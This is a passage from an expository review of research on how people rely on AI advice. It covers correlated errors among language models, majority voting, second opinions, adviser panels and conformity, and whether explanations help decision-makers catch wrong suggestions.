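As the correlation between advisers rises, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A doctor who sees three matching diagnoses can't tell from them how correlated the advisers are, so doesn't know which row of the table applies.

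Some patterns of error can make a majority less accurate than its individual members. Three advisers who are each wrong in 30 cases out of 100 make 90 errors in total. If no two errors fall on the same case, the majority is always right. If the errors always fall in pairs, two advisers are wrong together in 45 cases, and the majority is right only 55% of the time. When advisers differ in accuracy, the majority can also do worse than the best of them. If one is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best one.

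### How far language models share errors

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, which covered 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A hospital that buys its second model from another supplier may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects, especially if both models are accurate.

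Studies of newer models have found the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The average correlation between a leading model and one with downloadable weights was only 0.07. But combinations of models with less correlated errors did not always produce the most accurate majority, which is consistent with the earlier example of one strong adviser and two weaker ones.

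Forecasts from different AI models may overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The human range comes from research published in 2014 on different questions. Some of the models' correlation must also come from unforeseeable events, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

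The average correlation between pairs of models' errors can understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, and on 6 of 200 in a harder set. If their errors were independent, all 15 would almost never be wrong on the same question. Predictions based on the average correlation between pairs also gave far fewer such failures than occurred.

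In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who saw all 15 answers would nearly always have seen the right one. The majority answer was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On the questions they got wrong, models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

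Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, but the average model in their test was right on about 75% of questions, and the vote beat a model chosen at random by almost ten percentage points. The vote still fell far short of the roughly 98% that 15 advisers with that accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. Some of the shared failures came from the questions rather than the models. For example, one of the five questions that every model missed depended on a document the researchers had not supplied.

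### A second opinion beside the model's suggestion

People may not use agreement between advisers as these calculations imply they should. In three preregistered experiments, Lu and colleagues studied how people use one extra opinion. The experiments used the 20 film reviews described earlier, 15 of which the model judged correctly. The researchers recruited 428 people for the first experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A control group saw only the model's suggestion, and three other groups also saw another worker's verdict.

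The second opinions were real verdicts from a pilot study in which 34 workers judged the reviews without seeing the model's answers. The researchers used verdicts from the three workers who agreed with the model most often, the three who agreed about half the time and the three who agreed least. Readers can also work out how accurate these opinions were from the published agreement rates, because on a yes-or-no question anyone who contradicts a wrong suggestion is right.

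| Peers' agreement with the model | Peers right | Model right when a peer disagreed | Fall in over-reliance, d | Rise in under-reliance, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (77%) | 72% | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Medium (50%) | 52% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Low (30%) | 42% | 74% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

People with a second opinion followed fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly in any group. Most effects were small by the usual standards for Cohen's d. The tests treated each person's 20 decisions as if 20 different people had made them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

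The quality of the second opinions explains much of this result. The low-agreement peers were right less often than a coin toss would be. When one of them contradicted the model, the model was still right 74% of the time, compared with its usual 75%, so the disagreement gave almost no indication that the model was wrong. Even the high-agreement peers were wrong in most of their disagreements with the model. They also endorsed 60% of its wrong suggestions, whereas equally accurate peers whose errors were independent of the model's would have endorsed 28%. In every group, a person who couldn't judge a review at all would have done best to ignore the second opinion.

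A regression by Lu and colleagues implies that a typical person followed a correct AI suggestion on a typical review 87% of the time without a second opinion, and 67% when a high-agreement peer contradicted it. For wrong suggestions, the rate fell from 79% to 55%. The two drops are similar, but correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. Objections from the worst peers had about as much influence as those from the best.

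When a peer agreed with the model, people were no more likely to follow it than people who saw no second opinion, and in some groups they were less likely to follow its wrong suggestions. This may be because occasional disagreements made people warier of the model on every review. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the level of agreement as a rough guide to the model's accuracy without working out who was right about each review.

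The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Over 20 reviews, that means about 0.6 more right answers on the 5 reviews where the model was wrong and 0.9 fewer on the 15 where it was right. If the same two changes occurred with a weaker model, people would give more right answers overall once its accuracy dropped below about 66%. The same extra scepticism is therefore more likely to reduce accuracy as models improve.

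These results apply only to a limited extent to careful decisions, because the participants worked so quickly. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, so reading all 20 would take most people more than 20 minutes, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in under three minutes. People who skim have little to go on except the advice, whereas a doctor who has examined the patient might respond to a disagreement by looking again.

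The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. Some people were told that it came from another worker, and others that it came from a second AI model trained with a different algorithm. The label made no significant difference, and it had also made little difference to the physicians in the experiment that Sánchez cites. Under-reliance rose in all four groups with second opinions, over-reliance fell significantly in three, and accuracy fell significantly in two, one with each label. Because the "second AI" opinions were in fact the same set of human verdicts, the experiment shows how people respond to the label, but not how they would fare with a real second model that shares the first one's errors.

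### Second opinions on request

If the problem is that second opinions object to correct suggestions, people might do better by asking for one only when they doubt the model. In their third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues hid the peer's verdict behind a "Request" button. Just over a third of those who had the button ever clicked it.

On average, people who had the button still rejected more correct suggestions than the control group, and their over-reliance and accuracy did not change significantly. Most of them never saw a second opinion, so the offer alone may have made some people doubt the model, although effects this small (d of 0.12 and 0.16) could have other causes.

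Over-reliance was lower among people who used the button. Lu and colleagues matched each of the 31 people who had asked high-agreement peers with someone in the control group of similar age, education and other characteristics. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Those who asked were also more accurate (73% against 69%), but that difference could be due to chance. The 44 people who asked low-agreement peers also over-relied less than their matches, but they rejected more correct suggestions, so they gained nothing overall.

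This is weak evidence that asking helps, because the researchers chose the comparison after the main analysis and it covers few people. Matching people on background also can't correct for differences in attitude, since those who requested another opinion may already have been checking the model's suggestions more carefully. A more direct test is whether people asked more often when the model was wrong, and they did so only slightly. Among people who asked at least once, those with high-agreement peers asked on 51% of the reviews where the model was wrong and 47% of those where it was right. For those with low-agreement peers, the figures were 43% and 37%. If people can't tell when the model is wrong, a button for requesting second opinions reduces how many they see but does little to direct them to the cases where the model is wrong.

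Lu and colleagues propose two alternatives that do not depend on people's doubts. A system could show a second opinion only when the model's confidence is low, or show the majority view of several second advisers instead of one person's. Both would reduce objections to correct suggestions, provided the confidence scores are informative and the extra advisers' errors are reasonably independent.

### Panels of three and five

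Tsuchiya and Baba gave people more advisers and more time. Their 348 participants, recruited in Japan, each judged 50 profiles, which the researchers estimated would take about 50 minutes. Each person did one task, judging whether an American in the mid-1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an initial answer before seeing the advice, and these answers were right 64% of the time.

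The advisers were *decision trees* rather than language models. These simple programs reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the profile. The researchers selected 30 to 36 trees for each task, each of which was right on 35 of the 50 profiles. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short written explanation. People saw the advisers one after another and had to identify the features each explanation emphasized before moving on.

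In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, the median score was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy in predicting reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

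The gain from three advisers, which Tsuchiya and Baba take as evidence that small panels work best, may arise simply because the majority of three is right more often than one adviser. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, but the majority could be right up to 78.4% of the time if their errors were independent, and 74.2% with an error correlation of 0.5. Someone who followed a panel as readily as a single adviser would then score higher without using the advice any better. Consistent with this, no measure of reliance changed significantly with panel size in the income or dating tasks. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a group that sees the panel's majority answer presented as one adviser's suggestion.

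The lack of a further gain from five advisers is also hard to interpret. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that accuracy would have kept rising if people had counted votes. But with an error correlation of 0.5, going from three advisers to five would raise the majority's accuracy by less than three points, which could be hard to detect in groups of only 26 to 32 people. Five advisers also meant five explanations and five checks for every profile, so fatigue may have cancelled out a small benefit.

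### Agreement and conformity

In panels of three, people responded strongly to a unanimous vote. The table gives RAIR and RSR as percentages.

| Task | Changed a wrong initial answer when the majority was right (unanimous; split) | Kept a right initial answer when the majority was wrong (unanimous; split) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90%; 46% | 21%; 60% |
| Reoffending | 54%; 31% | 42%; 75% |
| Dating | 59%; 37% | 32%; 65% |

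Unanimous panels corrected more mistakes but also led more people to abandon right answers. Tsuchiya and Baba describe this as conformity, the tendency to adjust one's judgement to match a group's. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people gave the same obviously wrong answer as a unanimous group in 37% of trials. Psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, in which people assume the group knows better, from *normative* conformity, in which they want to fit in.

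Informational conformity can be sensible. Three independent advisers with 70% accuracy are right 92.7% of the time when they agree, so a person who is right 64% of the time should usually defer to them when they do. That person will lose some right answers when the whole panel is wrong, but will correct far more wrong ones when it is right. People who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel ended up right slightly more often than those who disagreed with a split one (57% against 51% on the income task). The drop from 60% to 21% therefore does not show that people were too easily led.

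The evidence for social pressure is thin. In every group, people rated the pressure they felt from the advisers at between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers tested 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the advisers' perceived intelligence. Three were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. In written comments, some participants described pressure, but others described counting votes. Another 88 people saw three-adviser panels with human faces, names and a conversational tone. One of them found an adviser called William "a bit pushy", but neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly from the plain version.

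It is also unclear how much of the response came from the agreement itself. The researchers assigned panel size at random, but not agreement, which depended on how the trees judged each profile. Simple programs tend to agree on clear-cut profiles and split on ambiguous ones, so unanimous and split panels advised on different kinds of case. The 21% also comes from a small, unusual subset of cases, those in which all three trees were wrong and the person had started out right. If the trees' errors were independent, a person would see a unanimous wrong panel only once or twice in 50 profiles. Shared errors would make such panels more common, but each person's score still probably depends on a handful of decisions.

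Comparing every possible vote shows a pattern the arithmetic does not predict. The table gives the switch fraction, which is how often people who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating | Majority right if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% | 70% |
| Two to one | 44% | 28% | 35% | 70% |
| Three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% | 70% |
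| Four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% | 92.7% |
| Three to none | 84% | 56% | 63% | 92.7% |
| Five to none | 88% | 67% | 65% | 98.6% |

People were less willing to follow a narrow majority than a lone adviser, and less willing to follow a four-to-one majority than three advisers who all agreed. If the advisers' errors were independent, the two options in each comparison would be equally strong evidence. People may give a visible objection more weight than a single vote deserves, as the film-review participants seem to have done. But if advisers split mainly on ambiguous profiles, a narrow majority is weaker evidence than a lone adviser, whose score also includes the easy profiles.

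The same uncertainty affects the finding that accuracy did not improve when five advisers split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and people's confidence did fall on the income and reoffending tasks. However, on profiles that divide the trees almost evenly, the majority may have been little more accurate than the participants, so even people who were not confused would have gained little from it. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing two groups the same profile, one with a unanimous panel and the other with a divided one.

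The two studies got different results when advisers agreed. On the income task, people were much more likely to switch after advice from a unanimous panel than from a single adviser (84% against 54%), but a peer's support for the film-review model had no such effect. The peers were anonymous workers of very mixed ability who gave no reasons, while the trees on the panels were all equally accurate and came with explanations. Participants in the two studies also spent very different amounts of time on each decision. Any of these factors could help explain the different results.

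A planned trial might help show how the source and number of advisers affect reliance on advice. In *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice*, Kitadai and Nakamoto (2026) registered a plan to have people count objects in a picture they had seen for about ten seconds, then receive advice from one human, several humans, one AI system or several. They planned for 240 people in a laboratory and 200 to 500 online. The registration, last updated in February 2026, contains no results. The main outcome is whether people change their answer, which would not distinguish good changes from bad ones. AI systems also tend to get the four pictures wrong. With 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 23 percentage points.

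### Several answers from one language model

Asking one chatbot the same question several times can produce different answers, somewhat like a panel of advisers, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when the answers conflict. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages based on answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers edited the passages so that they differed in main answer and wording but not in structure.

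People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. Their raw scores on three comprehension questions were similar to those of other people, but their scores were higher after the researchers adjusted for how many of the passages were right. This adjusted benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. Several people wrote that the conflict made them stop and think. With three passages, some took the answer that appeared twice. The comprehension score partly measures the quality of the advice, because the question about the main answer counted only the United Kingdom as correct. Someone who accurately read a passage naming Germany would get it wrong.

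When three passages split two to one, 27 of the 38 people who had started with the wrong answer (71%) switched to the majority's answer, as did 11 of the 16 who had started with the right one (69%). These shares are nearly the same, so the disagreement between passages made people less ready to follow the AI but no better at judging when to follow it. All these numbers come from a single trivia question and a model that is now several generations old.

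Almost everyone followed the answer they were shown when they saw only one passage or when all the passages agreed. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and saw only wrong passages, 18 abandoned their answer. Eight of the nine who saw three matching wrong passages did so, though all three came from the same model and two were paraphrases of the first.

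## Adding an explanation to one suggestion

An explanation gives people reasons for the model's answer, whereas a second opinion gives them another answer to compare it with. In most experiments, people who saw explanations followed the advice at least as often as people who didn't, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. Designers hope explanations will help people tell good advice from bad, and a few experiments have found large benefits. Comparing those experiments with the rest helps show what an explanation has to do to help.

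### Three accounts of what an explanation does

The most hopeful account is that reasons help people spot errors, as when the emergency doctor's model cites a long flight that the patient never took. Another possibility is that people treat a reason as a sign of competence, so the doctor trusts a model more when it discusses blood oxygen and heart rate fluently, whether or not the reason is any good.

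Other researchers argue that an explanation helps if it makes the suggestion much easier to check, as an arrow pointing to the blocked artery on a scan might.

| Account | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons expose errors | People follow at least as many | People follow fewer |
| Reasons are a sign of competence | People follow more | People follow more |
| Reasons change the cost of checking | People follow at least as many if checking is cheap | People follow fewer if checking becomes much cheaper, and about as many if it doesn't |

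The same explanation can affect people in different ways. The arrow may help a doctor who looks closely notice an error, but reassure one who doesn't. Experiments can help distinguish these effects only if they report results for right and wrong suggestions separately.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Many explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. For example, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might show that age and past convictions counted most. Even if that is accurate, nobody can tell from it whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld think most decisions are like this and that no method of explanation would make them easy to verify.

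Their standard may be too strict about partial evidence. A doctor who learns that the model relied on a smudge at the edge of a scan has reason to doubt the suggestion, even without knowing the right diagnosis. But this helps only because the doctor can see that it is a smudge, so some checking is still necessary.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, turned the effort account into a model in which people weigh effort against what they stand to gain. People can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it themselves or checking the suggestion. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it greatly reduces the effort of engaging with the task.

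Many earlier explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance because studying them was as hard as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which people could check the AI by doing the task themselves or by studying its explanation. Both were equally hard, so Vasconcelos was not surprised that people accepted the AI's answer without checking it.

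The reward for checking is often small. If a model is right 80% of the time, a perfect check changes the outcome in one case out of five. With 50 cents at stake, checking is worth an average of 10 cents, which pays for 30 seconds of work by someone who earns 20 cents a minute. If the model were right 98% of the time, checking would be worth one cent, or three seconds of work. People therefore have less reason to check more accurate models, unless errors are very costly.

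Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some people also saw the AI's route to its suggested exit, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right, up". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error.

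The table gives the main comparisons from three of the experiments. The published coefficients appear to be differences in log odds, and the last column converts them into odds ratios. A ratio of 5 means the odds of following a wrong suggestion were five times as high with the first display as with the second.

| Comparison | People | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation against highlighted route, easy mazes | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
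| The same, medium mazes | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| The same, hard mazes | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Written against highlighted route, medium mazes | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written against highlighted route, hard mazes | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| No explanation against highlighted route, hard mazes with bonuses | 114 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 11.8 |
| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents, hard mazes | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

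On hard mazes (50 by 50 squares), the highlighted route greatly reduced over-reliance, and it did so again in the experiment with bonuses. In an exploratory analysis, the highlighted route also raised accuracy. The written directions gave the same route but were harder to follow, and people who saw them over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. This supports the effort account, because if people took any explanation as a sign of competence, the written directions should have increased over-reliance.

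The results for easier mazes are less clear. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would make no difference on easy mazes, and they conclude that this was the case. But the interval includes both a fivefold increase in the odds and an eightfold decrease. People also followed far fewer wrong suggestions on easy mazes than on medium ones, which left little room for improvement. On medium mazes, the researchers predicted a benefit but did not clearly find one.

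In a small exploratory experiment, the display coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, to make errors impossible to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this display followed a wrong suggestion, but each faced only about three, so the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. A program that can tell when the AI's route crosses a wall could instead withhold the suggestion. In a hospital, an explanation is most useful for errors that software can't detect.

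In a final experiment, 76 people put a monetary value on different kinds of help. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand. Measuring the effort of checking in advance makes the effort-based account testable. Otherwise, a researcher can always say that an explanation failed because it was too hard to check.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Few explanations of a diagnosis or a loan decision can do that. The researchers also tried to keep trust out of the experiment by avoiding humanlike language, calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not revealing its accuracy. A fluent hospital chatbot has none of these restraints, so people may be more likely to take its explanations as a sign of competence.

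### Explanations in less convenient tasks

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared simple explanations with displays that forced people to think by making them answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or click to see it. The 199 participants made decisions about meals in photographs with advice from a simulated AI. They over-relied on the advice less with the forcing displays than with simple explanations.

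People gave the lowest ratings to the displays that reduced over-reliance most. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing displays also reduced reliance on right suggestions. The displays helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably needed help least. The maze experiments tested for a similar difference and found no clear sign of one on hard mazes.

Giving only part of an explanation is another way to make people think. The 2025 paper *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. They saw suggested solutions with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in these tasks, where people could check a solution without special equipment or hidden information.

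Clinicians often can't easily check an AI's suggestion. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning model and one of several explanations. A panel of specialists had agreed on the right choices. The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians did significantly worse than without help. An explanation can therefore be easy to understand without making the recommendation easy to check. For example, a clinician can see that a model chose a drug because of the patient's symptoms but still be unable to tell whether the drug will work.

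An explanation may also omit what the model missed. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. Twenty-three professionals judged five invented patients with the tool's score alone, then five more with the score and charts, one of which showed the features that had influenced it most. Each set contained one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. The tool assessed only the severity of COVID-19, so the chart of influential features could not show that these patients needed a bed because of complications related to their cancer treatment.

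The charts did not significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction or sense of understanding. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias, but the evidence is weak because everyone saw the patients in the same order and the comparison rests on one wrong recommendation in each set. The second error may have been easier to spot. Before the test, 20 of the 23 participants had wanted to know which features mattered, and 22 how uncertain the model was.

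McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when the explanation highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. An explanation that reveals a model's use of gender may be a good reason to stop using the model, but it does not show which of its answers are wrong.

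People may also avoid explanations. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalized women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. But when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial, which suggests that participants were put off by what they might learn about discrimination rather than by the effort. Chan also found that people undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

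Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, fit this mixed record. Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people given AI advice with explanations performed better than people with no AI. But they found no effect on performance from adding explanations to the AI's suggestion. Much of the benefit over having no AI may therefore come from the suggestion.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to this result.

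Some explanations may be useful even though the average effect is close to zero. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* cites explanations that made users more confident in some systems and more doubtful in another. If a few explanations are easy to check and most are not, a pooled result could hide the useful ones. Still, a designer who adds an ordinary explanation to a suggestion should not assume it will improve decisions without testing it.

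### A lower threshold for saying yes

People's accuracy can also stay the same while the kinds of error they make change, as happened in Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4 generated the AI's help in advance, and the researchers arranged for that help to be right 70% of the time.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of five designs, one of which had no AI. The table shows how the criterion, or threshold for saying yes, differed in the other four.

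| Design | Difference in criterion from no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People's ability to tell real themes from false ones did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was there, and those who also saw an explanation needed less still. The standard error of each difference from the control group was 0.06, so the further drop of 0.15 with an explanation is probably not due to chance. But the design with explanations also added signs of uncertainty, so the explanations may not account for the whole drop.

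Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it isn't clear that it does harm. Without AI, people had a criterion of 1.16, where 0 is neutral, so they were strongly inclined to say no. The criterion moved closer to neutral, to about 0.97 with the recommendation and about 0.82 with the explanation.

In a made-up example of what this could mean in practice, people distinguish targets from non-targets moderately well (a d′ of 1.5) with every display.

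| Display | Targets people find | Non-targets people report | Errors in 1,000 cases, half of them targets | Errors in 1,000 cases, 5% of them targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34% | 2.8% | 344 | 60 |
| Recommendation | 41% | 4.3% | 315 | 70 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 47% | 5.8% | 293 | 82 |

When half the cases are targets, the lower threshold reduces total errors. When targets are rare, as with cancers in a screening programme, the false alarms it adds outnumber the misses it prevents. But if missing a target were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the display with the explanation would do the least harm in both columns. We can't judge whether a lower threshold is a fault without knowing how common targets are and how much harm each kind of error does.

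People with only a recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per puzzle, while those with tools and no recommendation averaged 48.5. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, significantly lowered their threshold between the practice and test rounds, but the group with no recommendation and the group with no AI did not.

Task knowledge made people better at the puzzles but didn't affect their threshold, so Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. But their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles. Doctors or forensic analysts might behave differently, because they have professional rules about how much evidence is enough.

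### Written reasons from language models

Most older explanations were charts, highlighted words or lists of features. A language model can write a paragraph supporting almost any answer, which may make its reasons easier to understand and more persuasive, but no easier to check.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an explanation's style matters. Its 320 participants predicted whether a person in a census earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, accessed in March 2025. One group saw only this prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The words appeared gradually, as they do in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them.

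Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, but reliance did. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation of the model's reasons than with no explanation. There was weaker evidence that the persuasive explanation also increased reliance. With the extremely persuasive explanation, reliance dropped back towards the level without one, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

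The AI was right about 70% of the time, so accuracy should have risen if people had become equally more likely to follow right and wrong suggestions. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't rise because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. As with the second opinions on film reviews, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 70% of the time, following right suggestions 3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often leaves accuracy unchanged. If it were right 95% of the time, the same increases would raise accuracy by 2.5 points. An explanation can therefore look helpful with an accurate model even if it only makes people more compliant.

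About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when they had no explanation or a neutral one, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive styles, a difference that could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to the originals that they would not expect very different results, but they have not tested them on people.

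Sources may do more than explanations to help people rely on AI answers appropriately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched people use a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

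Both exceptions fit the idea that people need something they can check. They can look up a source, and they can spot a contradiction just by reading the explanation. But designers can't count on contradictions, because a model can argue consistently for a wrong answer, and newer models may contradict themselves less often.

Showing the probability that the AI's answer is right might also work better than a written explanation, but the evidence is weak. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave this probability. The researchers first presented the work as evidence of a "Persuasion Paradox". In an August 2026 revision, they reported that the differences between the four kinds of support were not quite statistically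 significant (p = .055) and concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

### Who can use a written reason

How much a written explanation helps seems to depend on what the reader already knows. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw similar images or an explanation from a language model.

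DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that, for members of the public, the written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other displays did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and 14.6% with the prediction alone. The competence account predicts this pattern. Because a vague reason is harder to prove wrong, the account also predicts the finding in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

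Physicians resisted wrong advice better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations helped physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. Physicians may have recognized when an explanation didn't fit the image, even if this did not lead them to a better diagnosis.

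HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Someone who has already examined the image can compare the explanation with their own reading.

Radiologists have benefited more clearly from seeing a model's reasoning. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, those who saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

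A radiologist can check step-by-step reasoning about a scan. If one step is that a mass has a smooth edge, the radiologist can look at the edge. A member of the public reading similar reasoning about a mole may not know what a smooth edge looks like or why it matters. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the images and models, so expertise may not be the only reason for their different results. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps can also change its answer, as asking for five diagnoses did. If it did so here, some of the 7.2 points would be due to different advice.

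### Trust, responsibility and the missing override

A person can use an explanation to check one suggestion and still end up trusting the system more in general. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects in an experiment where 200 participants classified prices with help from an AI. Some participants also saw which features had influenced each suggestion. These were conventional explanations, not fluent prose written by a language model.

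Matschak and colleagues counted how often people abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion, the reverse of what RSR measures. Explanations gave people a sense of transparency, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But that sense of transparency was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more mistakes. They found no comparable pattern when the AI could correct a person's error.

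If this is right, an explanation can both expose errors and discourage people from looking for them, and an experiment that measures only the overall effect may find none. The evidence for the two separate effects is weaker than evidence for an overall effect would be, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and people who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways. The experiment does show that the risk of misplaced trust predates language models.

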